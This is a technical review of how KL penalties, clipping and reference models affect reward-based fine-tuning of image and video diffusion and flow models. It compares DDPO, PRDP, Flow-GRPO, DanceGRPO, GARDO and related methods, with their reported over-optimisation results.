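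Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tested this baseline in *PRDP*. On 45 prompts, DDPO was stable with the baseline but unstable when they replaced it with one average for all prompts. They then trained on more than 100,000 prompts, where DDPO sees each prompt only about five times, too few to estimate a mean. Training failed, and the score on HPSv2, a reward model for human preferences, fell from 0.2685 for the original model to 0.2464. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the missing baseline was the cause. DDPO's substitute for a critic takes little compute, but it works only if training returns to the same prompts many times. Sampling a group of images per prompt removes that requirement.

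DDPO kept PPO's clipping but set the range to 0.0001 instead of the typical 0.2. Black and colleagues report only that they needed a very small value, and DPOK used the same range. Deng and colleagues found that DDPO was unstable without clipping, even on 45 prompts.

Black and colleagues briefly explain in an appendix why they left out the KL penalty. They acknowledge that a penalty is a common defence against over-optimisation, and refer readers to DPOK for a study of it. But they also cite Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty may be equivalent to early stopping. So they manually inspected the saved versions of each model and took their example images from the last version before quality began to deteriorate.

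This is a reasonable way to choose pictures for a paper, but using it as a general substitute for the penalty would require someone to inspect every run. It also stretches Gao and colleagues' finding, which came from a reward that covered whole answers. File size doesn't measure whether an image makes sense, so DDPO's setting was closer to Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment reward. In 2025 Flow-GRPO, which introduced a later image system, disputed that the two methods are equivalent for images.

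The appendix shows two failures. When rewarded for images that compress badly, the model eventually stopped drawing recognisable things and produced high-frequency noise. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals and LLaVA was the judge, the model learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. In one image, the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles fooled LLaVA.

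A third, less dramatic change may matter more. When Black and colleagues trained for agreement with the prompt, nearly all the images became more like cartoons or artwork, though nobody had asked for that. They suggest that drawings of animals washing dishes or playing chess may have been more common than photographs in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily. If the cartoon style came from the original model, a KL penalty might not help much. It should work better against the noise, which the original model would almost never produce.

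Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues saw the same drift in *iADD* (2026). For the prompt "a dog washing dishes", DDPO's images became more cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rose. They also compared methods at equal levels of variety, which neither 2023 paper did. Their own method's images matched the prompts better than DDPO's at every level.

### DDPO against DPOK

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with DPOK on four prompts almost identical to those Fan and colleagues had used. They used the same reward model and version of Stable Diffusion, and scored both methods after 20,000 queries to the reward model. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, scored higher on every prompt on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor.

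The penalty was far from the only difference, however:

| | DPOK | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes, β of about 0.001 | None |
| Source of the scores | Copied from the DPOK paper | New runs |
| Models | One for each prompt | One for all four prompts |
| Baseline | Apparently none in the single-prompt runs | Running mean and deviation per prompt |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

Black and colleagues say they took DPOK's scores from its paper, trained one model for all four prompts and kept most of their own settings. The learning rates differ by a factor of 30. The baseline could matter even more, since Fan and colleagues' critic had raised ImageReward by 0.65 on "A dog on the moon", one of the four prompts in the comparison. DDPO's advantage might therefore have come from its baseline or learning rate, so the comparison cannot show that the KL penalty held DPOK back.

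It does contain useful evidence about reward hacking. On "four wolves in the park", DDPO's aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries, which Black and colleagues read as significant over-optimisation. They considered it neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and the images at 20,000 queries still looked good. But they compared the two methods at a point in training shortly before this problem appeared on one of the four prompts. They could detect the over-optimisation only because they also tracked the aesthetic score, which the model was not trained on.

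Later papers dropped these qualifications. Deng and colleagues said they chose DDPO over DPOK as the main baseline because it performed better. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) cites Black and colleagues for the statement that a KL constraint over the denoising path gives subpar results.

### PRDP: the same penalty at different strengths

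PRDP, short for proximal reward difference prediction, starts from reward minus a KL penalty over paths, and turns it into a prediction task. For any two denoising paths a and b from the same prompt, the best policy should satisfy

log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) − log( π(b)/π_ref(b) ) = ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. This closely resembles DPO, but uses measured rewards instead of human choices, and newly generated images instead of a fixed set. Deng and colleagues also kept a form of clipping, without which training was unstable. The problem with starting noise applies here too: good starting noises would have to become more likely, but the policy cannot change their probability, so in general it can only satisfy the equation approximately.

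To test the penalty, Deng and colleagues trained models on the names of 45 common animals, with an aesthetic predictor as the reward. The predictor's score depends only on the image, so a policy can score well without following the prompt. After 250 rounds of training, DDPO scored well but produced similar images for every animal. PRDP with a β of 10 improved the aesthetic score and still generated the right animals.

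That contrast alone is weak evidence of what the penalty does, because the two methods also differ in how they learn. In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues changed only β in PRDP. With β at 0.1, the policy ignored the prompts, as DDPO had, and reached an even higher aesthetic score. Raising β raised the scores on HPSv2 and PickScore, two models that weren't used in this training and whose scores also reflect how well an image fits its prompt. With β at 10, the images fitted their prompts about as well as the original model's.

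This is the best evidence from these early systems that a KL penalty preserves something the reward doesn't measure. But a DDPO run stopped much earlier might also have kept the animals in its images. A larger β makes the policy change less in the same number of rounds, and the test compared models after equal training, not at equal aesthetic scores.

The KL penalty contributed little to PRDP's main results. For HPSv2, Deng and colleagues set β to 0.00003 on the small set of prompts and to 0.000003 on the large one. Even at the larger value, a reward advantage of just 0.01 multiplies an image's odds by exp(333) in the formula for the best policy, so the penalty imposes almost no limit. PRDP stayed stable on more than 100,000 prompts, where DDPO had failed, and raised the HPSv2 score to 0.3175. The prediction task and the clipping more likely explain that success.

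### Adding the penalty to DDPO itself

Anil and colleagues ran a more direct test, adding parts back to DDPO one at a time. They trained a later version of Stable Diffusion on 1,600 prompts, with a reward for how well the image matches the prompt. DDPO alone improved briefly, then collapsed after about 150 steps. Adding a penalty for drifting from the frozen original model prevented the collapse, but the gains stayed small. A larger penalty weight, β, kept the policy close to the original, and a smaller one left training noisy. Adding a running baseline for each prompt made training the smoothest of the three setups, but the improvement was still modest.

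These runs used a clip range of 0.1 or 0.2, at least a thousand times wider than DDPO's own, so the penalty may have made up for weak clipping. With the original range, DDPO scored 65.7 out of 100, slightly below the untrained model's 66.9, and adding the penalty and the baseline brought no significant gain. Anil and colleagues also tried PRDP and saw no significant improvement, possibly because they trained a small set of added weights, whereas Deng and colleagues had trained the full network. In this setting the penalty helped with stability, but something else limited the results.

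Their own method avoids DPOK's problem, which was that the divergence between final images can't be computed. The original model generates many images, and a program keeps each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the image's reward and r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept images follow exactly the distribution that maximises the KL-penalised objective. Ordinary training on them therefore targets that distribution without calculating a divergence, and the starting noise causes no bias.

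Strict selection wastes most of the images, so Anil and colleagues kept the best 10 of every 100, which corresponds to the same objective with a reshaped reward. The score rose to 70.5, and to 71.9 when they trained only the earlier, noisier part of the denoising path. The same model selected and scored the images, so the gains could reflect reward hacking. The method also depends on the original model producing some good images. The original model produced none for prompts such as the dolphin on a bike, so there would be nothing worth keeping, but DDPO improved on such prompts by generalizing from easier ones.

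## Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO: opposite choices on the KL penalty in May 2025

By 2025 several leading open image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, were flow models, which sample without randomness after the starting noise. DDPO and DPOK rely on randomness at every step, so neither method could train these models without modification. In May 2025 two teams adapted GRPO to flow models. *Flow-GRPO* kept the KL penalty and presented it as the remedy for reward hacking. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty and extended the method to video.

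Other researchers took up both recipes quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in the line of work that Flow-GRPO started. Developers still use DanceGRPO. Verl-omni's guide *DanceGRPO Trainer*, updated in September 2026, applies it to a recent video model.

### Why a flow model needs added noise

A flow model learns from mixtures of images and noise. For an image x_0 and Gaussian noise ε, the mixture at time t is

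x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

At t = 1 this is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the finished image. The direction from image to noise is ε − x_0. The network sees the noisy image, the time and the prompt, and predicts the average of that direction, called the velocity v. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step of size h against the velocity:

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · v(x_t, t)

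GRPO could still get a varied group of images by starting each one from different noise, but it could not train on them. At each step the model can produce only one next image from the current one, so there is no probability to raise or lower, and the ratio between the new and old policies is undefined.

Both teams solve this by adding fresh noise at every step, along with a correction:

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · v + (h · σ²/2) · s + σ · √h · z

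Here z is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. The correction s is the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the density of noisy images at time t, so it points towards noisy images that are more common.

The added noise spreads the images out, and the correction pulls them back. The noise changes the density p_t at a rate of (σ²/2) · ∇²p_t, and the correction changes it at a rate of −(σ²/2) · ∇·(p_t · s). These rates cancel because p_t · s = ∇p_t. Each path is now random, but the noise and correction together don't change the distribution of images at any time t, called the marginal.

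The sampler needs no extra network to find s. Rearranging the mixture formula gives ε = x_t + (1 − t) · (ε − x_0), so the model's estimate of the noise is x_t + (1 − t) · v, and

s = −( x_t + (1 − t) · v ) / t

The cancellation is exact only for very small steps and for a velocity that matches the density p_t. Flow-GRPO trains with 10 steps, because sampling is slow, and generates its final images with 40. Reinforcement learning also changes the velocity, which may no longer match the density. The images scored in training can therefore differ from those users get from the deterministic sampler.

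Xue and colleagues set the noise level σ to 0.3. They found that FLUX learned much less with a lower value, and that higher values sometimes left visible noise in the images after training.

### The KL penalty as a difference between velocities

Once the sampler adds noise, each step is a Gaussian with variance σ² · h, and the KL divergence has the same simple form as in DPOK: the squared distance between the two models' means, divided by twice the variance. The policy and the reference policy start from the same noisy image, so their means differ only because their velocities differ. The velocity appears twice in the step, once directly and once inside s. Collecting both terms, the distance between the means is

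h · ( 1 + σ²(1 − t)/(2t) ) · ‖v − v_ref‖

Squaring this and dividing by 2σ²h gives the penalty for one step:

KL = (h/2) · ( 1/σ + σ(1 − t)/(2t) )² · ‖v − v_ref‖²

The penalty is a weighted squared difference between two velocity predictions, and computing it takes one extra pass through the reference policy. As in DPOK, its sum over steps is only an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images.

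The weight depends heavily on the noise. Without noise, the penalty would be infinite for any disagreement, because two different deterministic steps have no outcome in common. Flow-GRPO sets σ to a constant times √(t/(1 − t)), which makes the weight proportional to (1 − t)/t. The same disagreement between velocities is then penalized 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1, near the end of denoising, as at t = 0.9. Early steps largely settle an image's layout, so the penalty restricts changes to fine detail much more than changes to composition. With DanceGRPO's constant σ of 0.3, the penalty would be only about twice as heavy at the late step as at the early one. The same β would therefore have quite different effects in the two systems.

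### What the penalty protected in Flow-GRPO

*Flow-GRPO* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three separate tasks, each with its own reward. The first reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right number of objects, in the right colours and positions. The second measured whether a program could read the requested words in the image. The third was PickScore, the reward model for human preferences.

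Flow-GRPO compared training with and without the KL penalty. It measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, using DeQA, a model that scores images from 1 to 5 and was not used in training.

| Task | Measure | Before training | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | DeQA quality | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
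| Text rendering | Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| | DeQA quality | 4.07 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Human preference | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| | DeQA quality | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

On composition, the versions with and without the KL penalty reached the same GenEval score, but image quality collapsed without the penalty and barely changed with it. Text rendering showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in quality. Neither reward penalised unattractive images, since an object detector can recognise two clocks in an ugly picture and a program can read a word on a smeared background.

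This reverses the finding from language models, where developers found it safest to drop the KL penalty when a rule supplied the reward. A rule that checks the answer to a mathematics problem covers nearly everything the user wants. GenEval's rule for counting clocks is also hard to game, but the user wants a good picture as well. Whether it is safe to drop the penalty depends on how much of the goal the reward covers, and a checkable reward can cover very little of it.

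With PickScore as the reward, image quality held up without the KL penalty, as one would expect from a reward that judges the whole image. But the images became less varied, and different random seeds gave nearly the same image for a prompt. Neither PickScore nor DeQA can measure this, since each scores one image at a time.

### Early stopping and the cost of the penalty

Flow-GRPO concluded that the KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Black and colleagues had argued that it was when they left the penalty out of DDPO. With a suitable penalty, Flow-GRPO's policy reached the same reward as without one and kept its image quality, though training took longer.

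The apparent contradiction with Gao and colleagues arises because they compared runs at the same distance from the starting policy, whereas Flow-GRPO compared runs at the same reward. In their experiments, a penalised run could reach a given proxy score with less drift than an unpenalised one. Once a policy has passed its peak in true quality, less drift means better output, so a comparison at equal reward would show the benefit of the penalty.

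Judging from the final scores alone, it is also possible that the run without a penalty may have reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with good images and then deteriorated as training continued. Stopping at the right moment might have prevented this, but only if someone had been tracking DeQA or looking at the images.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025), a later study of over-optimisation in flow models, tested the penalty again in its 2026 supplement. It compared Flow-GRPO training on text rendering with and without a β of 0.04, and confirmed that the penalty made learning much slower. This slowdown has encouraged researchers to look for less restrictive ways to keep the model close to the reference policy. GARDO, for example, penalises only selected samples and updates the reference during training.

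### A clipping limit that never took effect

The same study found a fault that complicates Flow-GRPO's ablation. Clipping should stop an update from raising the probability of a high-scoring sample too far. *GRPO-Guard* found that clipping never did this during Flow-GRPO training without a KL penalty. It acted only on samples whose probability had fallen too far, and mostly at the last denoising step.

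This is partly because the logarithm of the ratio π/π_old, averaged over samples from the old policy, equals minus the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. This average therefore drops below zero as soon as the policy changes. If individual samples stay close to the average, the ratio rarely rises above 1 + ε. Liu, He and Li describe the result as a leftward shift in the ratios, which PPO's symmetrical limits were not designed to handle.

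So the Flow-GRPO run without a KL penalty probably also lacked a working upper limit on its updates. The faulty clipping may have caused some of the fall in quality to 2.77, and a system with sound clipping might lose less quality when it drops the penalty.

GRPO-Guard rescales the ratios so that clipping works in both directions. It also balances the gradients across denoising steps. Without a KL penalty, it learned about as fast as the original method and over-optimised much less. On composition and text rendering, human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images from the two methods, both trained without a penalty, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's.

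The supplement shows that over-optimisation damaged both layout and fine detail during denoising. At the noisiest steps, the over-trained model already predicted a plain scene with little beyond the main objects, such as a dog and a table. At the final steps, it could no longer refine details and left noise and artefacts behind.

Like any form of clipping, GRPO-Guard does not keep the policy close to its starting point, so the team also combined it with the KL penalty. On text rendering, the combination consistently beat Flow-GRPO with the same penalty.

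### What DanceGRPO used instead

Xue and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, justify dropping the KL penalty in one sentence. They acknowledge that GRPO normally includes it to prevent over-optimisation, but report "minimal performance differences" without it. No table or figure in the paper compares runs with and without the penalty. The ablations cover which denoising steps to train on, how much noise to add, and whether to train on only the best and worst images from a larger group.

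DanceGRPO has other protections against reward hacking. All the images or videos in a group start from the same noise, and most of the image experiments include a version with a second reward.

Starting every sample in a group from the same noise makes the comparison between them fairer. Otherwise, some samples score higher because they started from better noise, which the policy cannot control. When the start is shared, differences in reward come from the noise added during denoising, and so from choices that training can reinforce. Xue and colleagues report that different starting noises always led to reward hacking and unstable training in video. They illustrate the failure with a video of a splash of water in a clear glass, made with the open video generator HunyuanVideo, but one example cannot show how much shared noise reduced the problem.

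Training on HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences, produced images that Xue and colleagues call "oily", so they added a second reward, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Because the two rewards use different scales, DanceGRPO normalises each within the group before adding the advantages. An oily image that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on HPS, but 1.5 below on CLIP because it strays from its prompt, gets a total advantage of zero.

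The results on two image generators were quite different:

| Model and reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | Pick-a-Pic | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untrained | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX, untrained | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
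| Trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

On FLUX, training on HPS alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561, while training on HPS and CLIP together raised it to 0.687. This is good evidence for adding the second reward, because neither run trained on GenEval. The choice of evaluation metric also matters, since the Pick-a-Pic score, which comes from another model of human preferences, was highest for the model trained on HPS alone.

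On the older Stable Diffusion model, training on HPS alone raised GenEval by 0.1, and adding the CLIP reward made almost no further difference. That model was already poor at composition, so it may have had less skill to lose. FLUX started with more of this skill, which HPS does not measure well, and training on HPS eroded it. A KL penalty is meant to preserve such skills, but DanceGRPO's table includes no run with one, so we can't tell from it whether a penalty would have worked as well as CLIP.

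### DanceGRPO on video

Finding a usable reward was harder for video. Xue and colleagues tried three reward models. VideoScore gave unstable rewards. VisionReward-Video rates 29 aspects of a video, and its ratings made sense overall but were inaccurate on individual aspects. They settled on VideoAlign, which rates visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt, but left out the agreement score because it was unstable.

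HunyuanVideo's visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion quality score from 1.37 to 3.85. DanceGRPO reports these as gains of 56% and 181%, but the percentages depend on where the scale's zero is, which is arbitrary in reward models based on comparisons. Both scores were also training rewards, so their rise shows mainly that the optimisation worked. The reward did not include prompt agreement and there was no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the videos faithful to their prompts.

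Human judgements are better evidence. Human artists preferred the trained model's outputs to the original's for HunyuanVideo on 200 prompts, FLUX on 240, and SkyReels-I2V, a model that animates a still image, on another 200. In these side-by-side comparisons, the improvements outweighed any damage from training. However, the comparisons don't measure variety, because a judge who sees one output from each model cannot tell whether another seed would produce almost the same one.

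### How both reports can be accurate

Flow-GRPO's table supports DanceGRPO's statement that the KL penalty makes little difference to performance, if "performance" means the trained reward. The penalty did not change the GenEval score, and it changed text rendering by one percentage point and PickScore by 0.1. A team that looked only at these numbers would conclude that the penalty slows training and does nothing useful.

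The two papers disagree even less once their rewards are compared. DanceGRPO trained mostly on models of human preference, which judge the whole image. In the one Flow-GRPO experiment with that kind of reward, image quality also held up without the penalty. The large loss in quality came with GenEval as the reward, which DanceGRPO used only for evaluation.

Both papers report that training can make images less varied. In an appendix, DanceGRPO compares sample images from before and after training, and the caption states that different seeds tend to give similar images afterwards. Flow-GRPO found the same loss of variety when training with PickScore without the KL penalty. Shared starting noise is unlikely to prevent this, because training then never compares images from different seeds within a group. The CLIP score would not prevent it either, because ten copies of one accurate picture all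 match the prompt.

DanceGRPO's appendix shows no run with the KL penalty for comparison, so it doesn't prove that dropping the penalty caused the loss of variety. It does show that the phrase "minimal performance differences" left out something users would notice, because someone who asks an image generator for four pictures usually wants a choice.

### Whether more rewards can replace the penalty

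DanceGRPO's second reward suggests that measuring more of what people want could be an alternative to the KL penalty, because it leaves fewer unmeasured qualities for the policy to damage. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested how far this works. They trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes of Janus-Pro, a model that generates images as a sequence of tokens rather than by denoising. They trained separate versions on HPS, on an object detector called Grounding DINO, on a language model that judges whether an image fits its prompt, and on HPS and the detector together.

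Each reward improved the scores most closely related to it, while other scores declined. The model trained on HPS made vivid, over-saturated images and lost accuracy in composition, and its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. The models trained to match prompts produced simpler scenes centred on single objects, with less realism and variety. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still over-saturated.

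All four versions also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with such an error and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. A tie counted as half a success, so guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Ties out of 202 |
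|---|---|---|
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 42% | 0 |
| DeQA | 51% | 0 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 143 |
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 2 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the object detector gave both images the same score in most pairs. Combining rewards works when one detects errors that another misses, as CLIP did for HPS on FLUX, but it cannot produce a strong signal against errors that none of them detects.

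Flow-GRPO's ablation used DeQA to show that the KL penalty preserved image quality, but DeQA could not reliably distinguish well-formed objects from deformed ones. The drop from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty is still convincing evidence of damage. The score of 4.01 with the penalty is weaker evidence that the images were sound, because DeQA could have missed some structural errors.

Hong and colleagues' remedy was another reward. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability that it answers "no". An automatic procedure refined the question with about 200 example images. The team then tested it on WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o rates the images. These are its realism ratings:

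| Training reward | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.647 |

Training on HPS made the small model more realistic and the large one less so. DanceGRPO's GenEval scores showed the same contrast between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. Two pairs of models are not enough to establish a rule, but both fit the idea that a stronger starting model loses more quality when trained on a narrow reward. If so, protection against drift becomes more valuable as generators improve. Combining the two original rewards brought the large model slightly above its starting point, and ArtifactReward improved it further, but its aesthetic rating fell from 0.676 to 0.588.

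The study did not compare training with and without a KL penalty, so it does not show that a penalty would have removed the deformed rackets and limbs. It might not have helped much, because image generators of this kind already make structural errors before reinforcement learning. A reward that detects these errors can make them less common than they were before training, which a KL penalty cannot do. The penalty does, however, limit changes that nobody thought to measure.

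A reward can cover variety only by comparing images with one another, so variety needs separate treatment. DiverseGRPO, one of the later systems that Liu and colleagues review, clusters the images in each group by content and gives a bonus to those in small clusters. It also keeps a KL penalty and strengthens it in the early denoising steps, where Flow-GRPO's formula gives the penalty the least weight. Together, these changes raised a measure of semantic variety by 13% to 18% at matching quality.

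## The reference model in image training: fixed, updated or removed

Flow-GRPO's KL penalty preserved image quality but slowed training. Several teams have since tried to preserve quality without the slowdown, mostly by changing which images the penalty covers or which model it measures drift from. Other teams train on pairs of images instead of a reward. Their loss includes the reference policy, so removing that policy requires a new loss.

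### The case against a fixed reference

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that a frozen reference policy can limit training because it is usually worse at the task than the policy being trained. As the trained policy improves, it moves away from the reference, and the penalty for doing so grows until it can outweigh the reward in the loss. Updates then shrink, and the policy stays close to what the reference could already do.

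Their remedy starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Dividing the formula for one image by the formula for another image with the same prompt removes the scaling constant:

p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β )

If the reference model gives two images the same probability, the reward alone determines which one the trained model favors. The reward does harm only when it is higher for the worse image, so He and colleagues conclude that only images with a misleading reward need a penalty. If two images earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under the reference. An image that the reference rarely produced remains rare, so they also conclude that the reference should change during training.

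The argument for changing the reference is the weaker of the two. The penalty keeps equally good images in their original proportions, which is also how it preserves variety. The formula describes the end result of training, not how long training takes. At a β of 0.04, one extra point of reward multiplies an image's odds by exp(25), about 72 billion, which would outweigh almost any gap in the reference's probabilities.

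A counting test by He and colleagues suggests that the problem is mainly speed. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven. The figures are shares of correct images.

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fixed reference, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
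| Fixed reference, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Both fixed penalties slowed learning on the trained counts. But the policy with a β of 0.01 still learned to draw ten objects, which the reference could rarely do, and it succeeded almost as often as the policy with no penalty.

A fixed penalty also needs the right weight, which can differ greatly between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two generators by passing the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. The penalty was the squared difference between the trained and original models' predictions. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) produced good images at a weight of 10, but the older and smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best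 at 0.1. In principle, too strong a penalty should leave the model unchanged, so the breakdown may have come from the optimiser rather than the objective. Finding a good weight is also slow, because each value the researchers tried took a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

They also object to giving the penalty the same weight at every denoising step. A penalty meant to protect variety should be strongest in the early steps, because those determine what kind of image emerges. Their solution leaves the reference out of training and uses it when generating images. Denoising starts by following the original model and gradually shifts to the trained one. Users can adjust the mixture without retraining. In a user study, this gave more varied and better images than the trained model alone.

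### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO applies the penalty to roughly the 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. To find them, it scores each image with two auxiliary reward models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and compares rankings within the batch:

suspicion = share of the batch the image beats on the training reward − average share it beats on the auxiliary rewards

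For example, an image with perfectly legible text might beat 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward. Its suspicion is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it would probably incur the penalty. An image that ranks high on all three scores would not. Using ranks avoids combining three different scales. The 10% share is a starting value that grows by a tenth when average suspicion rises above its recent range and shrinks by a tenth when average suspicion falls below that range.

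The auxiliary models' scores are not part of the reward. When He et al. included them, using a reward weighted 80% on text accuracy and 10% on each auxiliary score with no KL penalty, the policy took much longer to learn to render text.

The gate can only catch faults that the auxiliary models detect. When Hong, Kao and colleagues tested these models on deformed images, the aesthetic predictor did worse than chance and ImageReward did only moderately well. A policy that learned to draw bent rackets could therefore escape the penalty fairly often.

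### Replacing the reference during training

GARDO also replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy whenever the measured divergence passes 0.0001, or after 100 steps at the latest. A 2,000-step run therefore uses at least about 20 references.

GARDO makes two further changes, one to increase variety and one to reduce noise. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, as measured by DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. This gives more weight to good images that look different from the rest, without rewarding bad images for being unusual. GARDO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because in plain GRPO that division inflates tiny differences in reward.

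These are the results after 2,000 steps with GenEval, the object-detector benchmark, as the reward. HPSv3, a model of human preferences, was not used in training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Fixed reference, β = 0.01, also without dividing | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
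| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as training with no penalty and lost far less quality. Its HPSv3 score still ended below the original model's, while training with the fixed reference raised that score. But the fixed-reference run had also learned less by then, so a comparison at equal GenEval scores would have been more informative. Text rendering showed a similar trade-off after 600 steps, with GARDO ahead of the fixed reference on accuracy (0.92 to 0.86) and behind on HPSv3 (9.75 to 9.89).

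He et al. did not test the gate and the changing reference separately, so their table doesn't show which one restored the speed or whether either reduced quality. The diversity result also calls for some caution, because DINOv3 was used both to calculate the bonus and to measure diversity. Without the bonus, diversity fell below the original model's.

There is a theoretical reason to suspect the changing reference. Like clipping, a penalty against a recent copy does not limit how far the policy moves in total. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, worked out what happens if each round of training reaches its optimum before the reference changes. Every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after K rounds

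p(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp( K · r(x)/β )

where π_ref is the original model. Ten rounds at a β of 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.05. A one-point advantage multiplies an image's odds by 7.4 after the first round and by about 485 million after the tenth. GARDO changes its reference long before a round could reach its optimum, so it drifts more slowly than this, but nothing in the method pulls the policy back towards the original model.

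### A moving reference with a fixed anchor

Zhu and colleagues' method, centred reward distillation (CRD), uses a reference model that is updated during training for learning and a fixed one for protection. It trains on finished images with fresh noise added, which is faster than storing and replaying whole denoising paths.

Like DPO, CRD uses the fact that, at the best policy, an image's reward equals β · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the group's average from each side removes the constant, and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. PRDP did the same with pairs of images. In CRD, π_ref is a slowly updated average of recent policies.

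For protection, CRD adds a penalty against the pretrained model:

r(x) · β_init · ‖v(x_t) − v_guided(x_t)‖²

Here v is the policy's velocity prediction, r(x) is the raw reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and v_guided is the pretrained model's prediction under classifier-free guidance. With guidance, a sampler makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference. Developers generally use guidance with pretrained generators because it produces much better images. CRD trains its policy without guidance, so an unguided reference would pull the policy towards poor images. Choosing a stronger version of the same reference can therefore address part of the complaint that the reference is weaker than the policy.

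Scaling the anchor by the reward makes it adaptive. The anchor is a fifth as strong for an image with a reward of 0.2 as for one with a perfect score, so the policy can correct failures freely but has less room to exploit the reward once it scores well. Unlike GARDO's gate, this needs no auxiliary reward models. However, it restrains the policy on all high-scoring images, whether or not the score is suspicious.

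The results for text rendering on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium include DiffusionNFT, an earlier method that also adds noise to finished images and uses a moving reference:

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.279 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.196 |
| Flow-GRPO with a fixed reference | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.282 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.281 |

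DiffusionNFT's images became much worse, even though Zhu and colleagues took its scores from early in training, before the damage was at its worst. CRD avoided this, but its accuracy was five percentage points lower. CRD did no better than Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, so its advantage over that method is faster training.

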